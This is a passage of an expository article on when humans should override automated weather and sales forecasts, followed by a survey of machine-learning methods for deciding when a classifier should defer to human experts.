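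Widespread storms did arrive. Many places recorded about 10 mm and a few up to 50 mm. Sturrock and Griffiths judge that the edited forecast agreed well with the Bureau's briefings, interviews and social media posts. They do not compare it with the unedited forecast, so the case shows how the rule was applied but not whether applying it improved the forecast.

Over unburnt land, the forecasters would have been just as confident about the storms, and their edit would have improved the description just as much. But it would have changed fewer people's decisions, so under the matrix they would leave the automated forecast alone. The same reasoning applies to the invented example of 1,000 cases. A human review of a type B case prevents 0.23 errors on average, so it isn't worthwhile if a review must prevent at least half as much harm as an ordinary error causes. Now suppose that errors are ten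 times as harmful in 20 of the 100 type B cases. Reviewing one of those prevents as much harm as 2.3 ordinary errors cause, so a written rule should send those 20 to a human and leave the other 80 to the machine, even though the human is more accurate on all 100.

High stakes justify an override only if the human is likely to improve the answer. In type A cases, human decisions add 0.07 errors per case, so if each error is ten times as harmful, overriding does ten times as much harm. The matrix does not cover whether the forecaster or the system is more accurate, so the forecaster has to judge whether a change would be an improvement. The national procedures deal with this separately. According to Just and Foley, the procedures allow limited interventions where FirstCutForecast has known deficiencies and the weather would significantly affect the community.

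The Bureau could establish the known deficiencies by comparing past forecasts with observations. The matrix depends much more on professional judgement, because the forecaster on duty chooses both the probability and the value. Two experienced people could reasonably place the same storm in different cells. An organisation copying the method could reduce this problem by defining the value levels by facts that staff can look up, such as whether a fire is burning in the district.

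Even with such definitions, staff will misclassify some cases. In the invented example, suppose they miss 20 of the 100 type B cases and wrongly send 45 of the 900 type A cases to a human. If these cases are otherwise typical, errors rise from 57 to about 65, and reviews from 100 to 125. That is still fewer errors than the machine's 80, but the rule has lost about a third of its benefit.

### What forecasters record when they intervene

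Under the national procedures, forecasters record when and why they depart from the standard process. The Bureau intends to use these notes to improve both the procedures and the guidance. A saved copy of the guidance shows what a forecaster changed, but only the forecaster can say what they were trying to achieve.

The remedy depends on the reason for the edit. If forecasters keep adding thunderstorms that the automated forecast lacks, developers should improve the thunderstorm guidance. When Sturrock and Griffiths wrote, the Bureau was planning to forecast the probability of thunderstorms. They expected better guidance of this kind to reduce the need for edits like those of October 2019. FirstCutForecast had already automated one habitual edit, strengthening winds around high mountains.

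Other edits reflect a problem that Foley and colleagues call "service tensions", in which a single number has to serve several purposes with competing requirements. Forecasters had been balancing these requirements by hand, for instance by adjusting the maps to get sensible warning areas during significant weather. A more accurate model would still need those edits, so the Bureau had to redefine the services or add new quantities to the forecast, as it did when it separated the wind on the hour from the peak wind within the hour.

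Some edits are regular enough to need no judgement on the day. Loveday and colleagues give the example of the daily chance of rain, which the automated system set too low. Forecasters used past data to find the best correction for each area and then applied it systematically, gaining half a day to a day of skill. This override rule came almost entirely from data, and it was an obvious candidate for automation because a program could apply the corrections just as well once the forecasters had found them.

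A log of reasons lets the office compute the value added separately for each reason, and reasons that recur can become case types for the following year's measurements. The log alone cannot show that the edits helped, since a forecaster may give a good reason for an edit that makes the forecast worse.

### How the American service got there

The US National Weather Service adopted the same editing software in the early 2000s, several years before Australia. It let each of its 122 local offices develop its own tools, and the forecasts often did not match at the boundaries between offices' areas. In 2008 the Central Region, which has 38 of those offices, set up a team of managers and union representatives to look for a better method. The team found that a significant number of offices were not following the existing policy for days 4 to 7. It recommended abolishing the policy and investigating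 a blend of models to replace it.

The team developed its changes with the people who would have to use them. It got approval from a regional council of managers and union members, tested each change in a group of offices, adjusted it based on their comments, and returned to the council before introducing it across the region. It answered all feedback and adopted as many suggestions as it could. Just and Foley say that success with days 4 to 7 made offices more willing to accept the team's later proposals.

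*An Historical Overview of NOAA's National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Rudack, 2020) reports that by 2012, forecasts in the region had noticeably better verification scores for many weather elements. This is encouraging, but weather models were also improving, so the scores don't show how much the reforms helped. After Hurricane Sandy, the Service used disaster relief money from Congress to extend the region's methods to the whole country. The first version of the resulting National Blend of Models began operating in January 2016.

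Australia's reform came more from management than the American reforms did. It achieved a common process across the country, which the United States had not fully done by 2020, but Australian forecasters had less part in designing it and felt less engaged with it. The American reforms gave offices a common starting point and common tools but, unlike Australia's, did not specify in writing when a forecaster should depart from that starting point.

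Forecasters in both countries disliked parts of the new arrangement. Some felt they were being automated out of a job and giving up the work that had drawn them to meteorology. Some preferred to present one detailed, physically coherent scenario instead of a blend with blurred details. Others distrusted the data used to judge them. In the United States, the blend is corrected towards an analysis that combines observations with a weather model, and forecasters complained that this analysis damped the readings from weather stations. Australian forecasters had similar doubts about their analysis, so the Bureau scored its forecasts directly against station readings.

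### Whether a blend flattens extremes

The objection most relevant to override rules was that blending removes extremes. Suppose five models each predict 50 mm of rain over a different town and none over the other four. The blend averages these to 10 mm in every town, an ordinary wet day, even though every model predicts a flood somewhere.

Just and Foley reply that if the models agree on a high-impact event, the blend will show it. This is true, but it does not help when the models disagree, which they tend to do more at longer lead times, where the written rules restrict editing most. But if the forecaster does not know which town will flood either, moving the whole 50 mm to one of them would usually increase the error. Forecasting a 20% chance of 50 mm in each town is better, because it keeps the extreme in the forecast without implying that its location is known.

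The forecasters' concern has proved partly justified. Australian forecasters improved on the guidance for extreme heat in the summer of 2019–20. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) shows a forecast of Hurricane Melissa's winds 33 hours ahead. The version of the blend then in use predicted a top speed below 40 knots, although hurricane-force winds start at 64. The new version uses data from the National Hurricane Center and predicts much stronger winds. A rule requiring staff to check the blend's winds near any hurricane would have guarded against this defect until the developers fixed it.

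Blends can also exaggerate an extreme. The American system corrects each model using its errors from roughly the previous 60 to 120 days. When the first heat wave of the season arrives, those errors come from late winter and spring, and the correction can add warmth to a forecast that is already hot. A forecaster who always assumed that blends flatten extremes would raise the temperature further and make the forecast worse. An intervention rule therefore needs to state the direction of the expected error as well as the conditions in which it occurs.

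The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026) announced a repair for odd temperatures of this kind in July 2026. They were especially common during changes of season and notable on coasts and around the Great Lakes. Among other changes, the blend now gives older days less weight when calculating its corrections. Mountains cause different problems. *Use of National Blend of Models for Forecast Consistency* lists cold air pools, shallow cold air masses, local winds and precipitation type as difficulties in the western states. All of these can serve as case types because a forecaster can recognise them before the outcome is known.

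### What the two services do now

In the contiguous United States, the blend is now the official forecast for days 4 to 7. The Weather Prediction Center, a national office, makes minor edits in consultation with the local offices. For today and the next three days, local offices start from the blend and make their own changes, although Manikin and Rudack say the Service will soon pursue a national process for those days too. The latest major version went live in May 2026, according to NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026). It provides far more probabilities and uses forecasts from AI weather models.

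The American rule thus mainly governs who may edit and how far ahead. The forecasters' union, NWSEO (2025), agreed with the Service to make the blend the starting point for days 0 to 7 at every local office in the contiguous states. Offices kept the right to edit for accuracy and to use their own tools for conditions such as lake-effect snow. A second agreement, announced at the same time, let short-staffed neighbouring offices pool their staff and reduce their services. A right to override is of little use if nobody has time to look at the forecast, so staff shortages can reduce human review without anyone having measured whether that review still improved forecasts.

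Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has been replacing the model blend behind its official forecasts. *Enhancing NWP post-processing with IMPROVER* (Owen, Abellan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the old system took in and produced single forecasts, whereas IMPROVER works with probabilities throughout. The Bureau's *Understanding forecast accuracy and verification* (2026) states that forecasters compare forecasts with observations in near real time and update them when required, and that extreme conditions always receive extra forecasting effort. This fits the 2019 approach but is a much looser description than the matrix.

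### Keeping overrides in a separate layer

Both public services wrote their procedures for forecasters who edit the forecast itself. The Weather Company, an American business, chose a different design in 2014. Under its old system, human editing delayed each forecast by at least two hours, and newer model data might arrive in that time. The company considered removing people but believed that they still added value in about the first 60 hours of a forecast, especially for precipitation and unusual or dangerous weather. It decided to keep them on the condition that they caused no delay.

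*A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)*, by Rose, Eck and colleagues, describes an automated forecast that updates continuously, without waiting for forecasters. Senior staff can adjust the weights of the models blended in it. Forecasters make all other changes by drawing an area on a map and attaching an instruction, which is stored in a database separate from the automated forecast. When a customer requests a forecast, the software takes the latest automated values and applies any instructions that cover that place and time.

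The most important instructions are filters, which constrain the automated values. The company explains the system with an invented shift in which a forecaster called Marco expects cloud and moisture near the Great Lakes to keep the night from getting very cold. He draws a filter over the region that changes the forecast temperature to 32°F wherever it is below 31°F and cloud covers at least 75% of the sky. If the next model run predicts 34°F, the filter does nothing. If Marco had instead added four degrees to a forecast of 28°F, the same addition would have raised the new 34°F to 38°F.

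Each filter also has an end time. One of Marco's filters keeps the forecast from showing snow accumulation near Lake Superior during the day at points below 800 feet, and it expires in the evening, when he expects snow to settle. For a line of severe storms, he makes the filters last only a few hours, in case nobody has time to revisit them. He also emails his colleagues that he needed those filters because the automated short-term forecast moved the storms in the wrong direction. Each filter is a small intervention rule that a computer can carry out, with a place, a condition, an action and an end time.

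Storing the filters separately makes overrides much easier to measure, because the company can produce the same forecast with and without them. That comparison would not show the effect of changes to the blend's weights, which affect both versions. The company could also test a proposed filter on past forecasts before using it. Rose and colleagues report better temperature and precipitation forecasts after the change but attribute much of the improvement to the new automated system. They give no separate figure for the filters, which were based mainly on the forecasters' experience.

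The company surveyed its forecasters in June 2015, nearly a year after the launch. One said that preparing the first 60 hours for a third of the country used to take up to two hours and now took about 30 minutes. Another had found it hard to accept that earlier edits had helped less than expected. The most common complaint was that forecasters could not see the combined result. They could check a single point immediately, but maps took half an hour or more to update, so they had to look for bad forecasts by clicking on points until they happened to find one. Filters also piled up on top of each other in busy weather. Any organisation that stores overrides separately needs a quick way to show its staff the final output they are correcting.

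### Adjusting sales forecasts

Companies that forecast demand for their products use a similar arrangement. Software predicts sales from past figures, and planners adjust the prediction for factors those figures don't reflect, such as a promotion next month. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

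*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives more detail on the same research. The companies, all based in Britain, were a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Planners at the food company adjusted 91% of their forecasts. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. Adjustments at the three companies other than the retailer reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points.

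More than a third of the upward adjustments at those three companies moved the forecast in the wrong direction. If the software predicts 600 units, a planner raises this to 650 and customers buy 580, the error grows from 20 units to 70. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They think large adjustments did better because a planner needs nerve to make one and usually has solid information. Many small ones seemed to be tweaks meant to show that the planner was doing the job.

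The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, which is deliberately higher than the most likely level of sales. Their upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, but measuring them against actual sales was unfair, much as the Bureau's early wind comparisons had been unfair to its forecasters. However, the retailer had never defined what its "forecasts" were, and other managers could easily have mistaken them for expected sales.

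The data suggest that planners should make only substantial changes to a forecast, and should raise it only for a specific reason that they have written down. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that a complete ban on upward adjustments at the three companies would have increased the improvement from 3.6 points to over 20. They don't recommend a ban, because planners sometimes know about a promotion that the software doesn't account for. The figure probably overstates the benefit of a ban, because percentage errors are larger for forecasts that are too high. A forecast of 100 when 50 units sell is wrong by 100%, while a forecast of 50 when 100 units sell is wrong by only 50%. A company that loses customers whenever it runs out of stock may care more about avoiding forecasts that are too low.

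Written reasons would have helped separate the real promotions from the hopeful guesses. Fildes and Goodwin also surveyed companies, and 69% claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that the researchers observed did so effectively.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) re-analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found the same main pattern. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when large. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed instead to react to cues of little or no relevance or value. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the original study, but the wider range of data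 makes it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to that study's four British companies.

Of these rules, the one for sales forecasts is based most directly on recorded outcomes. It is also the easiest to get around, because it depends on the size and direction of the adjustment, which the planner chooses. The Bureau's rule depends on lead time and weather, which the forecaster cannot choose. Large sales adjustments did well when planners made them for good reasons, but a planner who learns that the company rejects changes below 10% can propose 11% without knowing anything more about next month's sales.

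A company can also correct the adjustments instead of forbidding them. The 2025 study found that a bias-correction procedure improved the adjusted forecasts. If past upward adjustments were twice as large as they should have been, for example, the company could halve each new one. This would keep some of what a planner knows about a promotion while removing the usual optimism. The company would have to re-estimate the correction regularly, since planners who notice the halving may start to double their adjustments.

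## Training a policy that chooses between machine and human

The written rules in forecasting offices sort cases by a few features that anyone on duty can recognise, such as how many days ahead a forecast is. A trained deferral policy can use everything in the input, including combinations of features that people would not think to write down. But training it requires past cases with the machine's answer, the human's answer and the outcome. Engineers often begin with a simpler policy that ignores the human.

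### Handing over when the machine is unsure

This policy goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied how a classifier's error rate falls as it leaves more cases undecided. Under Chow's rule, the machine decides a case if its confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer, reaches a fixed threshold. Otherwise it hands the case to a human.

Suppose a rule hands a case to a human whenever the machine's probability of being right is below 0.80. If the machine is 70% likely to be right and the human 60%, the rule hands over the case and raises the chance of an error from 30% to 40%. If the machine is 90% likely to be right, the human is 97% likely, and a review counts as 0.02 of an error, the rule lets the machine decide at an expected loss of 0.10, although handing over the case would reduce the loss to 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. No single threshold fixes both mistakes, because the first case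 needs a threshold of 0.70 or lower and the second needs one above 0.90.

Chow's rule goes wrong here because it assumes that every handover carries the same penalty. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that this amounts to assuming the human's accuracy is known and constant. The invented example of 1,000 cases meets that assumption, since the human is right on 88% of both types. If a review counts as 0.05 of an error, the right confidence threshold is 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83. The machine then keeps type A, where it is right 95% of the time, and hands over type B, where it is right 65% of the time. This works only if the machine's confidence is calibrated within each type, because a machine that was wrongly 95% confident on type B would keep those cases too.

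*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma detection program that is very inaccurate on tumours without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the program should have answered itself. The paper proposed training the program to take the doctor's errors into account, and called this learning to defer.

### What the policy should minimise

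Learning to defer starts from the loss of the whole system, human included:

*L = average over cases of (1 − r) × [machine wrong] + r × ([human wrong] + c).*

Here *r* is the policy's choice, 1 for handing the case over and 0 for letting the machine decide, and *c* is the review cost. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the objective counts the human's loss on cases handed over and the machine's loss on the rest. A policy that hands over exactly the type B cases has a total loss of 45 + 12 + 100*c* over the thousand cases. Madras and colleagues prove that if the human's loss is the same on every case, the objective reduces to the older one with a constant cost per handover.

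Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the policy that minimises this loss. With the review cost included, it hands over a case when

*q(x) − c > p(x),*

where *x* is everything the policy can see about the case, *p(x)* is the probability of the most likely answer given *x*, and *q(x)* is the human's chance of being right given *x*. This is the basic test applied to a single input instead of a case type. It keeps the first of the two cases above, because 0.60 is less than 0.70 even before the review cost, and hands over the second, because 0.97 − 0.02 is more than 0.90.

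The human may know things that are not in *x*, and *q(x)* averages over them. A policy cannot take into account that this particular professor has a broken leg. It can at most learn that people tend to do well on cases that look like this one, perhaps because they often have extra information about them. The value of a trained policy therefore depends on whether one can tell from the recorded data where the human's private knowledge is useful.

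The objective can also include goals besides accuracy. Madras and colleagues add a penalty for differences in the system's false positive and false negative rates between two groups of people. If a judge is biased against one group and the program is less so, the penalty pushes the policy to hand the judge fewer of that group's cases.

### Deferral as one more class

Engineers can't train a neural network on *L* directly. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss, but a small step usually doesn't change the number of errors. Researchers therefore replace *L* with a smooth loss, called a surrogate, and try to prove that minimising the surrogate also minimises *L*.

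Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A classifier for ten kinds of object gets an eleventh output. A function called softmax turns the eleven scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the system takes whichever option has the largest share. The loss on one training case is

*−log s(correct answer) − [human right] × log s(defer),*

where *s* is the share of an option. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the correct answer's share grows. The second does the same for the "defer" share, but only when the human was right.

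Suppose that the shares are 0.5 for "yes", 0.2 for "no" and 0.3 for "defer", and that "yes" is correct. If the human was right, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.3 ≈ 1.90. This loss is smallest when "yes" and "defer" each have a share of 0.5, so training raises the score of "defer", lowers the score of "no" and leaves the score of "yes" unchanged. If the human was wrong, the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and training raises the score of "yes" and lowers the other two. Over many cases, "defer" gains a large share on the kinds of input that the human handles well.

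This surrogate is consistent, which means that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimising it yields the optimal policy. It was also easy to adopt, because it needs only one extra output and a different loss function.

### Estimates above 100%

A policy trained this way can make the right choices and still give impossible estimates of how good the human is. Consider a single input *x* on which the possible answers have probabilities *η₁*, *η₂* and so on, and the human is right with probability *q*. The average loss on that input is

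*−η₁ log s₁ − η₂ log s₂ − … − q log s(defer).*

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + *q*, because the probabilities of the answers add up to 1. When the shares have to add up to 1, a sum of this form is smallest if each share is proportional to its weight. So at the optimum

*s(defer) = q / (1 + q)*

and each answer's share is *η* / (1 + *q*). Dividing everything by the same number does not change which option is largest, so the choice is correct. If "yes" has probability 0.8, "no" 0.2 and the human is right with probability 0.9, the shares are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, and the system defers.

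Solving the equation for the human's accuracy, *q*, gives *q* = *s* / (1 − *s*), where *s* is the "defer" share. *q* is a valid probability only if *s* is at most 0.5, but the softmax doesn't enforce this limit. A share of 0.6, for example, gives an impossible accuracy of 150%. Even within the limit, the conversion magnifies errors. If the correct share is 0.45 and the network outputs 0.50, the estimate of the human's accuracy rises from 82% to 100%.

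Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The expert was right on 75% of pictures from five of the classes and 20% of pictures from the other five. For 39.4% of the test pictures, the estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100%. Capping those estimates at 100% makes them valid probabilities, but they are still badly wrong because the expert was never more than 75% reliable. After capping, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 7.58 percentage points on average.

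An organisation that only wants a yes or no on each handover may not care whether the values of *q* are believable. But it needs believable values if it wants to subtract a review cost from them or decide which cases should get the last available reviewer. A doctor who receives a deferred case may also want to know how often doctors get such cases wrong.

Verma and Nalisnick's fix is to drop the softmax and train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option. One estimates whether the picture shows a cat, another whether it shows a dog, and the last whether the human will be right. Each gives a probability between 0 and 1 without any conversion. This one-versus-all loss is also consistent, and it reduced the average miscalibration in the same simulation to 3.01 points. Its drawback is that the answers' probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, so the system can assign 70% to "cat" and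 60% to "dog".

Cao and colleagues later showed that the fault appears in any loss of this kind that treats "defer" exactly like the other options, so the softmax itself is not the cause. *q* is a different sort of quantity because the answers exclude one another, whereas the human can be right whichever answer is correct. Their loss applies a softmax to the answers alone and estimates the human's accuracy with a separate formula.

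They tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a simulated expert who was right on 94% of the pictures in 60 of those classes. The original softmax method handed about 60% of the pictures to the expert and had an error rate of 18.7%. The new method handed over about 15% and had an error rate of 19.3%. The difference in error rates is within the experiment's noise, so the new method is much better unless reviews are almost free. The error rates alone don't show this advantage.

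### Why more experts can make it worse

When a policy can choose among several experts, it has a separate "defer" output for each. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that training with more experts often produces a worse system, even though an ideal policy could ignore any expert who didn't help. They added simulated experts on dogs, each specialising in different breeds, to a classifier for ImageNet, a large picture collection. As the number of experts rose from four to 20, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-versus-all loss.

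The derivation above explains the softmax result. With several experts, the divisor grows from 1 + *q* to 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. With 20 experts who are each right 80% of the time, the divisor is 17. An answer with a probability of 90% then has a target of 5.3%, and another with 10% has a target of 0.6%. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 80 points to less than five. A network trained on limited data can easily fail to learn a gap that small.

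Liu and colleagues fix this by rewarding only one correct expert on each training case, the one the network already scores highest. This keeps the divisor below 2 however many experts there are. With 20 dog experts, the error rates fell to 41.3% and 42.3%. The method also helped with real annotators on two sets of biomedical images.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the remedy has its own side effect. When two experts are both right, training raises the favourite's score and lowers the other's, so a small early lead can become permanent. In a simulation with a rare specialist, the method never chose the specialist on cases that both could answer. Montreuil and colleagues use a softmax for the answers and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert, with no shared total. On CIFAR-10 with 32 largely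 redundant experts, their system was right on 91.9% of pictures, compared with 90.8% for a classifier working alone, 85.9% for Liu and colleagues' method and 78.3% for Cao and colleagues'.

Each of these papers reports that its own method did best, often in simulations built to expose a fault in earlier methods. The rankings may not carry over to another organisation's experts. The more useful finding is that several published methods did worse than the classifier alone, so a trained policy has to be compared with the classifier alone on cases not used in training.

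A policy that picks the best of many experts also tends to overestimate the accuracy of the one it picks, and no loss function removes this error. Suppose 20 people are each right 85% of the time, and the policy's estimates of their accuracy are off by about five points in random directions. The highest estimate will then typically be around 94%, so the policy would choose that person over a machine that is right on 90% of the same cases.

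### Training together or adding a policy afterwards

The methods described so far train the classifier and the policy together, which researchers call one-stage training. Two-stage training starts with a finished classifier and trains only the policy. An organisation that has bought its model, or uses one too large to retrain, has to use two-stage training.

The argument for training the classifier and the policy together is that the machine can specialise in cases people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between "yes" and "no". No line separates the two answers in the larger group, but the human gets every case there right. A line works well in the smaller group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups at once and probably fails on both. If it is trained together with a policy, it can fit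 the smaller group while the policy sends the larger one to the human.

The example depends on a very limited classifier and on free reviews, since the human ends up with most of the cases. Mozannar and Sontag expect the largest gains where data or model capacity is limited. A model flexible enough to handle both groups gains nothing by leaving one to the human. Even for limited models, the surrogates do not guarantee the benefit. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the early surrogates and their extensions lack realizable *H*-consistency. A loss with this property leads training to a classifier and policy that make no errors, if such a pair exists among those permitted. The proofs of ordinary consistency cover only models with unlimited flexibility. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) is part of a line of work that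 tries to obtain both guarantees.

Specialisation can also leave a classifier poor at the cases it has learned to leave to people, which matters when nobody is available. The newest of the repairs, Montreuil and colleagues' method, largely gives up specialisation. The part of its loss that trains the classifier's answers does not depend on whether the experts are right, so the classifier learns to do as well as it can on every case, much as it would if trained alone. The main remaining benefit of joint training is that the classifier and the policy that chooses between machine and human can share the lower layers of a network.

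Adding a policy to a finished model is simpler and cannot damage the model. Madras and colleagues describe a version that needs only the model's score and uses two thresholds. The machine might answer "no" below 0.2 and "yes" above 0.9, and hand over everything in between to the human. Unlike Chow's threshold, these are set using the human's actual record. But the policy still treats two patients with the same score alike, even if doctors judge one patient's disease well and the other's poorly.

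A policy that also uses the input can tell them apart. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that when there is one expert, all errors are equally bad and human review carries no penalty, training such a policy is an ordinary yes-or-no classification problem. Cases where the machine and the expert are both right or both wrong drop out because the choice makes no difference. On the rest, the policy learns to predict which one was right.

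In the invented example, if the parties' errors are independent, about 181 of the 1,000 cases remain. The human was right in about 31 of the 39 remaining type B cases and about 40 of the 142 remaining type A cases, so the policy should learn to hand type B to the human and leave type A to the machine. Only 39 of the 1,000 recorded cases bear on what to do with type B, and a policy that splits them further by ten or twenty features will mostly fit noise.

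With a review cost, the other cases matter again. Handing over is then worthwhile only if

*P(only the human is right) − P(only the machine is right) > c.*

For type B the left side is 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23, the same value added as before. Suppose that in a subgroup of cases the human and the machine differ only 5% of the time, but the human is right in nine out of ten of those disagreements. The value added is then only 0.045 − 0.005 = 0.04, and most reviews would confirm the machine's answer. A policy trained only to predict who is right when the two disagree would send all of these cases to a human.

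The two-stage approach extends to numerical predictions such as temperatures, for which *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (2024) gives losses with similar guarantees. It also extends to several experts. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues treat the finished model as one more expert, so the policy only has to learn which expert to choose.

### Review costs and limited staff

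Including the review cost in a one-stage loss can train the model to give weight to wrong answers. In Mozannar and Sontag's general surrogate, an option's weight is the highest cost of any option on that case minus its own cost. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, a review costs 0.05 and the human is wrong. Deferring then costs 1.05, a wrong answer costs 1 and the correct answer costs 0. The correct answer gets a weight of 1.05, but the 99 wrong answers get 0.05 each, or 4.95 in total. On such cases, training pushes the correct answer's share towards 1.05 / 6, or 17.5%. Without the review cost, that share would be pushed towards 100%.

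Liu and colleagues describe earlier research showing that this effect weakens the classifier and grows with the number of classes. There are special losses and later corrections for it. A simpler solution is to leave the cost out of training and subtract it when comparing *q* with *p*. This again requires a calibrated *q*, but it also lets the organisation change the cost without retraining.

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers but no set cost per review. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains that a review cost can stand in for a cap on the share of cases handed to humans, because raising the cost lowers the share until it meets the cap. Finding the right cost by trial and error might mean training a new policy for every value, so the paper instead adjusts a threshold on the trained policy's scores.

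The organisation can rank the cases that would benefit from review by estimated value added and hand over as many from the top as staff can review. If staff can review only 50 of the invented cases, all 50 should come from type B, and the total number of errors is about 68 instead of 57. Reviewing one more case would then save 0.23 errors, a figure the organisation can use to judge what extra staff would be worth. If staff can review 150, they should still review only 100, because reviewing type A adds errors. Ranking by the machine's uncertainty instead would repeat the mistake in Chow's rule.

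People work day by day, so a cap over a whole year is not enough. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides the cases into batches, such as a day's work, and limits how many cases each expert can take from each batch. With these limits, giving a case to the best expert for it may reduce the total number of correct answers. Suppose Anna and Ben each have time for one of two cases. Anna is right on 95% of cases like the first and 94% of cases like the second, while Ben is right on 90% and 60%. If Anna takes the first case and Ben the second, they get 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct answers on average. If they swap, they get 0.94 + 0.90 = 1.84.

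This calculation needs the whole day's cases at once. When they arrive one by one, the policy must reserve some capacity for more valuable cases that may come later. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that also learns during operation who is good at what, while keeping each person's workload within a long-run limit. Most earlier methods learned this in advance from a fixed dataset.

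*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a fixed language model backed by a limited team of experts, where the burden of a handover depends on how busy the team is. A review at nine in the morning may take only the reviewer's time, while one at four in the afternoon also delays everyone already in the queue. The same case could then reasonably go to a human in the morning and stay with the machine in the afternoon. The system also has to learn from expert answers that arrive late and only for the cases it handed over.

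### Paying for the human answers

Training a deferral policy requires data on how people perform on cases that the machine would normally decide. With several experts, the standard methods need an answer from every expert on every training case. At €40 per review, having five experts review 10,000 cases costs €2 million.

DeSalvo and colleagues reduce this bill for cases whose outcomes are already known. Their method asks at most one expert about each case:

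1. Keep a set of candidate policies that fit the answers collected so far about equally well.
2. When a new case arrives, pick one expert at random.
3. Ask that expert with a probability that depends on how much the remaining candidates disagree about them on this case. If the candidates agree, the answer would teach little.
4. Give each answer a weight of one divided by its chance of being collected, so that the sample still represents all the cases.
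5. Drop the candidates that now fit clearly worse than the best one.

An expert's answer counts ten times if the expert had a one-in-five chance of being picked and then a one-in-two chance of being asked. In experiments, policies trained this way were as accurate as those trained on every expert's answers, but used less than 40% of the queries. The reduction grew with the number of experts. If one of the candidate policies fits the data perfectly, the number of queries provably grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases need about twice as many queries.

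Another way to save money is to pool answers from many people. Madras and colleagues think this could work because human decision makers tend to make similar mistakes. The policy then learns how accurate a typical reviewer is, so it may hand a case to someone who is much worse than average at that kind of case. Pooling therefore suits a large team of similar reviewers better than a small team of specialists.

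Once the policy is in use, it collects answers only from the party it chose. If it stops sending one kind of case to people, it will get no new data on whether they have become good at it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing a party at random in a small share of cases, in a system where experts can also come and go. One person's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) handles this by giving the policy that person's results on recent cases.

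### Asking a human and then correcting the answer

Under ordinary deferral, the human's answer becomes the system's answer, so an expert who makes predictable mistakes is less useful than they could be. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision to ask an expert from the decision to accept the answer. Its system can ask an expert for an answer, correct it and deliver the corrected version.

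They give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are three degrees too warm on average and its remaining squared error is 1, so its total squared error is 3² + 1 = 10. If the system's own forecast has a squared error of 4 and consulting the weather model adds a penalty of 1, the system should not defer, because 11 is more than 4. If the system first subtracts three degrees from the weather model's forecasts, the total falls to 1 + 1 = 2, and the system should consult it every time. The same arithmetic holds for a human forecaster with a steady bias.

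The final prediction is

*expert's answer + correction(expert's answer − system's own prediction).*

The correction can depend on how far the human and the machine disagree. It might leave small differences alone and shrink large ones. The system sets the correction before the result is known and improves it after each outcome. Halving planners' upward adjustments to sales forecasts would be a simple correction of this kind.

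The system has to learn the correction and the value of asking at the same time, which is difficult. Its early corrections are poor, so the expert seems less useful than they will once the correction is right. If the system stops asking then, it never gets the answers it needs to improve the correction. Montreuil and colleagues calculate how much of the observed error could come from the unfinished correction, and have the system keep asking as long as the expert might still prove worth the fee. For a new expert, the system starts with a correction learned from all the experts together.

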